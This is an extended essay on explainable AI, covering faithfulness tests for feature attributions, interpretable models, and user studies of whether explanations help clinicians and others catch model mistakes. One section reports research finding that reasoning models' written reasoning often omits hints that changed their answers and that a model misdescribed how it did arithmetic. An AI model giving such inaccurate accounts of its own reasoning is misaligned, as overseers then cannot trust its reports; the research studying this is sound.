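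X-rays also create a technical problem because no two are the same. An ideal reasoner who knew the data could recognise every image and always be right. To avoid this, Hullman and colleagues group similar images and let the reasoner see only the group. They check that the reasoner's decisions work almost as well on data they held back. They also warn that the ceiling may no longer hold if people in a study see the original images, so they advise showing participants the grouped versions. Physicians diagnose from individual X-rays, so for a hospital the ceiling is an estimate that good physicians might beat.

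The team used earlier experiments to study decisions by real people. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants judged whether online reviews were genuine or deceptive, and a correct answer was worth 1. One explanation was a heat map of the ten words that most influenced the model. Another was a placebo that highlighted ten words at random. Even the random heat map had a behavioural value of about 0.07, or about seven more correct answers per 100 reviews.

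The random words contained no information about which reviews were fake. They may have made people read more carefully or follow the model more often. Either way, a positive behavioural value is not evidence that people understood anything. If the hospital only wants better decisions, it may not care why they improved, but then it doesn't need to require an explanation.

The last demonstration concerned model internals. Hullman and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and an auditor had to decide which kind of model had written a given text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Each explanation described in words the one to five most important of its 8,192 features. The language model Qwen3-14B both wrote the descriptions and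 acted as the auditor, so the results are evidence of how much it gains from its own descriptions. Human auditors could do much better or worse.

### Whether understanding matters apart from decisions

Some people will object that understanding is valuable even if it never improves a decision. Colaner observes in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* that nearly everyone agrees explainable AI is valuable but they disagree widely about why.

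The objection is strongest in science. Boge argues that scientists who use AI ultimately want to understand the phenomenon they study, such as how proteins fold, and not merely to predict it. He adds that understanding the model is only a way to reach that understanding. His view therefore fits Buchholz's account, in which an explanation is a means to an end, better than a framework in which the end must be a decision.

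In a hospital, much of the apparent value of understanding for its own sake may come from decisions nobody has thought of yet. A physician who learns that a model ignores patients' medication may not use this when she orders biopsies, but she might need it next year, when the hospital asks her whether to use the model on another ward. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) deals with such cases by weighting each decision a listener might face by how likely it is. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the physician will have to advise on the other ward, and the explanation would improve that decision by 0.3, it is worth 0.03 to her now, more than the 0.02 it was worth for biopsies.

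Often nobody can list the possible decisions, let alone their weights. The same paper suggests a general substitute, which assumes that a person who asks why something happened can use information about its causes. This is reasonable for a teacher or a scientist but risky in a requirement, because a vendor could always claim that an explanation will be useful one day.

A reader of Hullman's blog offered a harder example. An AI counsellor correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The explanation is that the physics department mistreats women. Some students who learned this would enrol anyway out of indignation, which is a worse decision by the counsellor's measure. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanation should cover cases in which the researcher has misdescribed the decision. The example shows that the person who chooses the utilities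 can get them wrong, and that an explanation may be how the decision subject finds out. It doesn't quite show that understanding matters apart from decisions, since the student uses the explanation to make one.

The same reader thought that subjecting people to an opaque system may fail to respect them as persons, and Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, connects the case for explanation with procedural justice. These reasons concern the patient or the applicant more than the operator. Someone who insists that physicians must understand the outputs they act on, even when patients gain nothing from it, can no longer justify the requirement by saying that it helps catch errors. They would also have to say how many missed diagnoses they would accept in exchange for that understanding.

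## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

In Lai and Tan's experiment, people got better at spotting fake reviews even when the highlighted words were random. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without being true of the model. The operator argument, however, requires explanations that are true of the model, because the nurse is supposed to judge a score by the reasons for it, and she can't do that if the reasons on her screen had no part in producing the score.

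*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli et al., 2025) gives the example of a credit model whose explanation cites "employment stability" although the model doesn't use it. A loan officer would probably accept this explanation because people with steady jobs do tend to repay their loans. But he would be relying on what he knows about borrowers, so he would find it just as plausible whatever the model did. The explanation might even fit most of the scores. If the model uses income, people with steady jobs will usually score well because they usually earn more. But an applicant who has just started a well-paid job could also score well, and employment stability wouldn't explain that score.

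Researchers can't directly check an explanation against how an opaque model produced its output, so they rely on indirect tests. They test whether the explanation changes when the model does, whether different methods give similar explanations, and whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model does when the inputs change.

### Scrambling the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, usually a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the map would look different if the network had learned nothing.

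In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps at each stage. In a second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on the result. Such a network can only memorise the wrong labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be explaining what the properly trained network learned about the images.

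Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that outlines objects without any trained model.

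The result for Integrated Gradients, another popular method, was mixed. With several layers scrambled, a viewer could still make out the bird, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the prediction no longer matched the original ones. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel and a baseline, often a black image. With a black baseline, every background pixel in a picture of a white digit on black gets zero whatever the network does, so the shape of the digit always shows up.

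A method that passes has only been shown to depend on the model, and it could still describe the model wrongly. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and the networks were trained to identify one or the other. A plausible reason is that when a picture contains only one object, nearly every map will highlight it, so the maps of good and bad networks look alike. A hospital should therefore ask for this test to be run on the kind of images it uses.

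### Comparing different methods

If one explanation method attributes a patient's high score to her heart rate and another attributes it to her age, a nurse might suspect that at least one is wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such disagreements occur in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They mostly ignored the exact numbers because different methods use different scales.

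The team turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method's top three factors for a pneumonia score are heart rate, age and blood oxygen, while another's are age, heart rate and temperature. The methods share two factors out of three, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Their sign agreement is also 2/3 if both shared factors raise the score in both explanations. But neither shared factor has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0. A stricter measure combines sign and rank, and the last two compare how the methods rank a set of features chosen by the user.

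Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 American defendants by seven features each, and a model predicted whether their risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool used in criminal courts, would be high or low. The methods agreed fairly well on the top five features, but any two lists of five from seven must share at least three, which guarantees a feature agreement of at least 0.6. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, the result depended on the size of the features. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), while Integrated Gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings of single pixels were almost unrelated (0.001).

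Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, so these figures don't show that most explanations are false. In the invented loan formula from earlier, 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, the gradient for income is +2, since more income raises the score. Integrated Gradients, with the average applicant as its baseline, gives this applicant's income −2, because she earns $10,000 less than average. Krishna and colleagues' measure counts the opposite signs as a disagreement about the direction of income's effect, but both values are correct. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true either, since two methods may share a flaw.

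So disagreement is mainly a warning to find out which question each method answers. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Some preferred the method with the better theory or the more recent paper. Others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. That is a dangerous way to catch errors, because when a model has learned something absurd, such as that asthma protects pneumonia patients, the true explanation looks wrong.

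The paper reports that 86% of practitioners had only arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements or didn't know how to resolve them. This figure comes from the 14 participants who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. This is good evidence that the difficulty exists, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

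### Changing the inputs

The most direct check is to use the explanation to predict the model's behavior, then test the prediction. For example, if an explanation attributes much of a patient's score to her heart rate, we can predict how the score would change if her heart beat slightly faster, then run the model with that change.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't reliably answer this. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and it has two defining properties:

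- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the comparison cases. The loan applicant scored 3 and the average applicant 8, and her contributions of −2 and −3 add up to −5.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

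The trouble comes from completeness, which many people regard as a virtue. In the earlier formula, heart rate adds (x − 70)² / 100 points to a risk score. A patient at 110 beats per minute gets 16 points and a patient at 70 gets none, so with 70 as the baseline, a complete method must give heart rate a contribution of 16. In a second model, the points climb to 20 at 100 beats and then fall by 0.4 for every further beat. This model also gives 16 points at 110 and none at 70, so the contribution is again 16. But at 115 beats the first model gives 20.25 points and the second gives 14. A nurse who sees "heart rate: +16" can't tell whether a faster pulse would raise or lower the score.

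The theorem generalises this. Imagine someone who uses an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Her specificity is her chance of being right about a rising model, and her sensitivity is her chance of being right about a falling one, in each case for the model on which she does worst. For any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rising" scores 1 and 0. The theorem therefore means that no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

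The result depends on three conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and the comparison data must include values outside the small range in question. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and very differently elsewhere, which is true of moderately large neural networks but not of a straight-line formula. Third, the person must know nothing about the model except the attribution, and must do well on every model that could have produced that attribution.

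Real training might rarely produce the awkward models used in the proof, in which case attributions would work well in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, which makes sense because they describe the model's behaviour near the case in question. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

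They propose rerunning the model with the feature changed instead of relying on an attribution. The nurse, for example, could type a different heart rate into a box and see the new score. The number of runs needed rises steeply when many features are tested together. In one of their examples, the model's output changes by at least 1% somewhere within a 5% change in the features. By their formula, about five runs would detect this more than 90% of the time for a single feature, but ten features together would need roughly 20,000. Changed inputs can also describe patients who don't exist, such as one with very low blood oxygen and otherwise perfect measurements, and the model's output for them may be a poor guide to how it treats real patients.

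A later paper, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), includes a different impossibility result, in which ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Attributions to whole groups of features avoid the problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to their mathematical assumptions, such as the baseline and the way the method alters inputs. They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist. A requirement that allows feature attributions should at least make the vendor state the assumptions behind them.

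Retraining a model can also change its explanations. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, two training runs on the same data may produce one model that relies on income and another that relies on the ratio. Each explanation could be true of its own model, yet the bank's stated reasons would change when it switched models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable rankings of this sort in 68% of 77 public datasets. The preprint misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so the exact figure needs independent confirmation, but retraining can change explanations whatever that figure is.

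No single check settles whether an explanation is faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that tests based on scrambled models, altered inputs and retraining measure different things, so an explanation method can pass one and fail another. An operator who wants to know how a score would change needs a method that has been tested on whether it predicts such changes correctly, and has passed.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

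Cynthia Rudin would make these checks unnecessary by not using post-hoc explanations. In her 2019 paper, she argues that an explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the model for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models whose own calculations people can follow.

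Against the usual objection, Rudin argues that such models are not generally less accurate, especially on tables of meaningful features such as age or income. She reasons that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses only a defendant's age, sex and criminal record. On data from Broward County, Florida, it predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

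In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression and a neural network both reached 84% accuracy on the COMPAS data. On a set of German loan applications, logistic regression reached 74% and the network 70%, a difference of only eight applicants in a test set of 200. Krishna and colleagues weren't trying to find the best possible network, so their results don't prove that a complex model couldn't have been more accurate. Together with the pneumonia model, the results suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume a simpler model will be less accurate on its data until someone has built both kinds and compared them.

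The comparison is often impossible for other tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models when they are feasible, but concede that nobody knows how to build one that can do what a large language model does. In such cases, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, add that even an accurate interpretable model may be too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for risk scores and loan decisions, but much less useful to a doctor who wants a system to summarise a patient's notes.

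### Language models that state their reasons

An operator can ask a language model for its reasons, and many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A model generates these reasons the same way as the rest of its text, one piece at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it reached the answer. MYCIN's explanations could look similar, but they displayed rules the program had actually run.

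A model's written reasoning can affect its answer only if the model writes it first, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. Even then, the original question is also part of the input and can affect the answer directly. Suppose a doctor types that she suspects flu and asks for a second opinion. The model might answer "flu" because she suggested it, after writing reasoning that mentions only the fever and the headache. Rewarding correct answers in training doesn't by itself correct this, because the reasoning can be misleading even when the answer is right.

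In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

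These rates apply only when a hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that 75% of everything in a chain is false. The models could often answer the questions without much written work, and a chain may reveal more when a task is too hard to do without one. Still, the experiment resembles the case that matters to an operator, in which something improper influenced the output and she is reading the reasons to detect it.

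Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that researchers in 2026 still define a faithful chain of reasoning in several incompatible ways, and they don't treat the existing tests as evidence that such chains are generally faithful. A hospital should therefore ask for a test of the particular model it plans to use.

Stated reasons can still be useful if the operator checks them as arguments. If the model says it recommends a drug because the patient has a certain infection and isn't allergic to the drug, the doctor can check both facts, whether or not they influenced the model. This can expose a bad recommendation, but it won't reveal an influence the model left out. To test whether her own suspicion of flu influenced the model, she could delete it from the question and ask again.

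### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Evidence from a model's internals can therefore show that a stated reason is false, which reading the model's text could not establish. But the researchers found that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

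Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, thinks this kind of work succeeds in finding the exact causes of a model's behaviour, but he sees scale as the difficulty. A person can't follow billions of separate operations, so researchers have to group them into larger parts that people can name. Each name, such as "fever" or "toxic language", is a new claim about the model that may be wrong.

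One way to test such a claim is to change the named part and see whether the output changes as expected. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, the tools that Hullman's team used to describe a model's internal features, did worse on this test than simpler methods. They also criticize the settings of these tools, such as how few features may be active at once, for the same reason they criticize LIME's.

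In 2026, research on a system's internals is more useful to developers and auditors, who can spend weeks on one suspicious behaviour, than to a nurse with a patient in front of her. She could benefit indirectly if they found a faulty mechanism and added a warning about it to her screen.

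## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

If the operator argument is right, explanations should make people better at catching a system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by giving some people an AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation.

Explanations are meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Operators can err by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or rejecting correct advice (underreliance), and an explanation can reduce one error while increasing the other.

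### What a sound test needs

A hospital that wants to test explanations of its pneumonia scores could randomly divide its nurses into four groups, who all judge the same patients:

| Group | What the nurses see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The patient's data | Shows how well nurses do alone |
| AI only | The data and the score | Shows the effect of the score |
| Placebo | The data, the score and a meaningless explanation | Shows the effect of having something that looks like an explanation |
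| Explanation | The data, the score and the real explanation | Shows, against the placebo group, the effect of what the explanation contains |

The explanation's behavioural value is the difference in decision quality between the explanation group and the AI-only group. The placebo group is necessary because even random highlights improved people's decisions in Lai and Tan's study.

Researchers also need to report results separately for cases when the AI is right and cases when it is wrong. Suppose the AI scores 100 patients and is right about 80. Without explanations, the nurses accept 80% of its correct scores and 40% of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong score leads to the right decision, they decide correctly about 64 + 12 = 76 patients. Explanations make them more trusting, so they accept 90% of the correct scores and 60% of the wrong ones, and decide correctly about 72 + 8 = 80 patients.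 Their accuracy rises, but they catch only 8 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 12.

The hospital could get the same 80 correct decisions by letting the AI decide alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem throughout the earlier experiments it reviewed. In one, people judging fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such experiments, explanations can appear useful just because they make people defer to the AI more. A better test uses a task in which people and the AI are about equally accurate.

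Some experiments test only cases where the AI is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit in its title, but the advice was correct in every case participants saw, so anything that made them trust it more would have improved their accuracy.

A test that includes the AI's mistakes needs many participants, because mistakes are a minority of cases. Suppose nurses catch 40% of wrong scores without explanations, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with them. The standard formula gives about 385 decisions about wrong scores in each group. With six wrong scores per nurse, that means about 65 nurses per group, or about 130 if each nurse's decisions tend to be similar (a correlation of 0.2). Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found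 that 88.2% of 220 papers with user studies gave no reason for their sample size, and 68.2% drew conclusions that went well beyond the people they had tested.

The participants should be real operators, or people with similar knowledge, such as nursing students near the end of their training. A crowd worker who reads that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia may not realize that this is odd.

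### Understanding a model and still missing its mistake

Post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful, so when they don't help, it is hard to know why. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 lay participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula.

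The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw identical predictions, but differed in whether the formula behind them used two features or eight, and whether people saw the formula or only its output. Everyone could see the same eight facts about each apartment.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so by one common standard they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

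The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw the formula could see the cause of this mistake, yet they corrected it less than people who saw only the output. A second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices had the same result.

The researchers had invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price. But the results for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms support the finding. People who saw a formula made larger errors in estimating its price than people who saw only the output, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

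Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause, and their last two experiments fit this. When people estimated every price before they learned about the model, those who then saw its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People seem to have been studying the formula when they should have been looking at the apartment. A hospital could guard against this with little effort by asking the nurse for her own judgement before showing her the score.

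The participants were not estate agents, who might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. In the first two experiments, they were also paid a flat $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to check anything.

### Explanations that persuade people either way

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They paid the workers for each correct answer and chose an AI about as accurate as the workers. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. After screening, each group had about 100 people.

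Seeing the AI's answer and confidence improved people's accuracy on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%. People who also saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer reached 88%, which was not significantly different. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

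On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations for the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left the average flat. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

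The law school result is weak evidence about understanding an AI, because the explanations did not describe how the model had chosen its answers. One of the researchers wrote them, condensing a test-preparation book's argument for each correct answer and composing equally confident arguments for the wrong ones. Good arguments for wrong answers unsurprisingly persuade people, so systems that can write a good argument for anything could mislead them.

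*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the rest were community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation to pass or fail each entry from GPT-4, a large language model, and some saw both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it.

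Over 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the AI's written reasons made people rely more on its recommendations without strengthening their own judgement. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes their finding that recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons may also have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. The study is closer to real work than most experiments, but nobody knows for certain which ideas are promising, so "quality" depends on the benchmark the researchers chose. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and a newer one might give reasons that are better or only more convincing.

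### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the hospital example. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

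Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six more with a model's predictions. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of those predictions. For three of the six patients, the researchers had made the model systematically biased.

| Condition | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
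| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage. The experiment is strong evidence that these explanations did not solve the problem, but it can't show that they had no effect.

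According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from the patient's bones should have ignored the model. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians may not have understood what the highlighting meant, or they may have understood it and followed the model anyway.

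*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes another experiment with specialists that also found little benefit from explanations. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The heat map's extra 0.8 points amount to seven more correct readings out of 875, and the surgeons had more practice by then. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

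### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Highlighting words in a short review, for instance, hardly makes it quicker to read. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and often reasonably decide to trust the AI without checking.

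To test this, they gave participants mazes with four possible exits and an AI that named the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Across five experiments with 731 people, they varied the effort and the reward:

- **Difficulty of the maze.** The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people with the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice.
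- **Difficulty of the explanation.** When the AI described the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people overrelied on it about as much as they did with no explanation.
- **Visibility of the mistake.** When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people were in this group.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

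This is good evidence that people don't inevitably miss an AI's mistakes. But it does little to support premise 3, that people can tell when an output is wrong only if they understand why the system produced it. A participant who follows the path to a wall can see from the maze that the answer is wrong, without knowing how the AI works. There was no AI to understand, because the researchers had simulated its answers and drawn the paths themselves.

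Many real decisions have no equivalent of the blue path. A surveyor can check a proposed route against a map, but a doctor cannot check a predicted risk of death against a patient's chart in the same way. Also, if software can detect that an answer is invalid, it could withhold the answer instead of drawing a path for someone to check.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one, and it was the partial explanation that reduced overreliance. Buijsman cites the paper as another case in which explanations helped by making answers easier to check, but the experiments suggest a different cause, since a partial explanation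 leaves people with more to work out for themselves than a full one does.

This approach is called cognitive forcing, because it forces people to think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions of it on 199 people. Together, the three versions reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. A hospital that chose software by nurses' preferences might therefore reject the version that helped them catch the most mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing made people reject more correct advice.

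### How people rely on AI without explanations

If people already judged unexplained advice well, explanations would have little left to improve. Several experiments that Buijsman discusses suggest that they don't.

Stating a system's accuracy has little effect on how often people agree with it. In a study by Yin and colleagues (2019), people who were told a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who were told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time.

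More accurate AI can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse overall, spent less time and clicked less than those whose AI was 75% accurate. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, since checking brings less benefit when the AI is rarely wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will lead to more accurate decisions.

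Other people ignore good advice. Buijsman reports that Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the answer from an AI that was 86% accurate and let them reconsider. In the group without explanations, participants' accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, and those who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman concludes that the AI's accuracy made no difference because people didn't follow its advice.

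The figures don't quite support this. If people had changed their minds in a random 28% of disagreements, an AI that was correct on 86% of the reviews would have raised their accuracy to about 64%. The reported drop fits almost exactly if the AI was correct on only half of the reviews they saw. Researchers often choose such a balanced set to study responses to right and wrong advice separately. If this study did so, the drop shows what happens with an AI that is wrong half the time, and sticking with one's own answer was not such a bad policy.

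Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either just the answer or the answer and an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. People who had relied on it most while it was accurate then did worst overall. Buijsman takes this as evidence that explanations keep people alert. That may be right, but a reader can check each step in the explanation of a puzzle's answer without knowing anything about the chatbot.

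### Two readings of the null results

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which combined many experiments on human decisions with AI help. Roughly half of the experiments included explanations, and these did not significantly improve decisions. (Accounts of the meta-analysis sometimes confuse its number of effect sizes with its number of studies, which is smaller because one study can report several effects.)

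This average combines very different situations. Showing people a path through a large maze helps, while showing neurosurgeons a heat map adds almost nothing, so a hospital shouldn't use the average to predict how well explanations will work in its own software. But the average is evidence against assuming that explanations help in general.

One possibility is that understanding a system doesn't help people catch its mistakes. The apartment experiments are the best evidence for this, because people who saw the two-feature formula could predict the model better but were no better at noticing a large mistake. However, the finding that visible formulas made people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price combines the two-feature group with the eight-feature group, whose members were the worst at predicting the model, so it doesn't isolate the people who understood the model.

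Buijsman prefers the other reading, that the explanations produced no understanding and so the experiments never tested whether understanding helps. He points out that in several experiments with null results, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting the system's outputs for new cases. Jabbour's remark about her clinicians also suggests this. If this reading is right, critics can't use the null results to show that operators don't need to understand AI outputs. But vendors can't claim that such explanations meet an explainability requirement either, because on this reading they failed to explain anything.

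The two readings may fit different cases. The apartment buyers seem to have understood the formula but not paid enough attention to the apartment, while the clinicians may not have understood the heat maps.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, suggests instead that the usual systems give people the wrong kind of help, because they recommend one option and explain it without offering useful information about the others. Miller thinks cognitive forcing only partly corrects this, because the system still explains only its own choice. He would build decision support around the hypotheses a person is considering. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting the evidence for both possible answers. In a pilot, this reduced the harm when the AI was wrong but helped less when it was right, and in the main experiment it made no significant difference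 overall.

The null results don't test premise 3 directly, whichever reading is correct. Premise 3 says that understanding is necessary, so the evidence against it comes from people who catch mistakes without understanding. The maze participants did this. So did the people who saw only the apartment model's output, who corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment more than those who saw the formula. A defender could reply that people can inspect apartments and mazes for themselves, and that operators need explanations most when they can't inspect the case themselves.

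### An experiment that could separate the readings

To find out whether understanding helps, researchers would have to make sure some people understand the system and then see whether they catch more mistakes. Comparing participants who happened to understand with those who didn't would not be enough, because a nurse who is quick to grasp how a model works may also be quick to spot a misdiagnosis for unrelated reasons.

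So the researchers should assign understanding at random, as far as they can. The hospital could divide its nurses into four groups:

- **Score only.** These nurses see the patient's data and the model's score.
- **Ordinary explanation.** They also see the three factors that did most to raise each score.
- **Taught explanation.** They see the same factors, but first practise with the model until they can answer what-if questions about patients they haven't seen before.
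- **Taught medicine.** They see only the score, but spend the same amount of time practising on pneumonia cases without the model.

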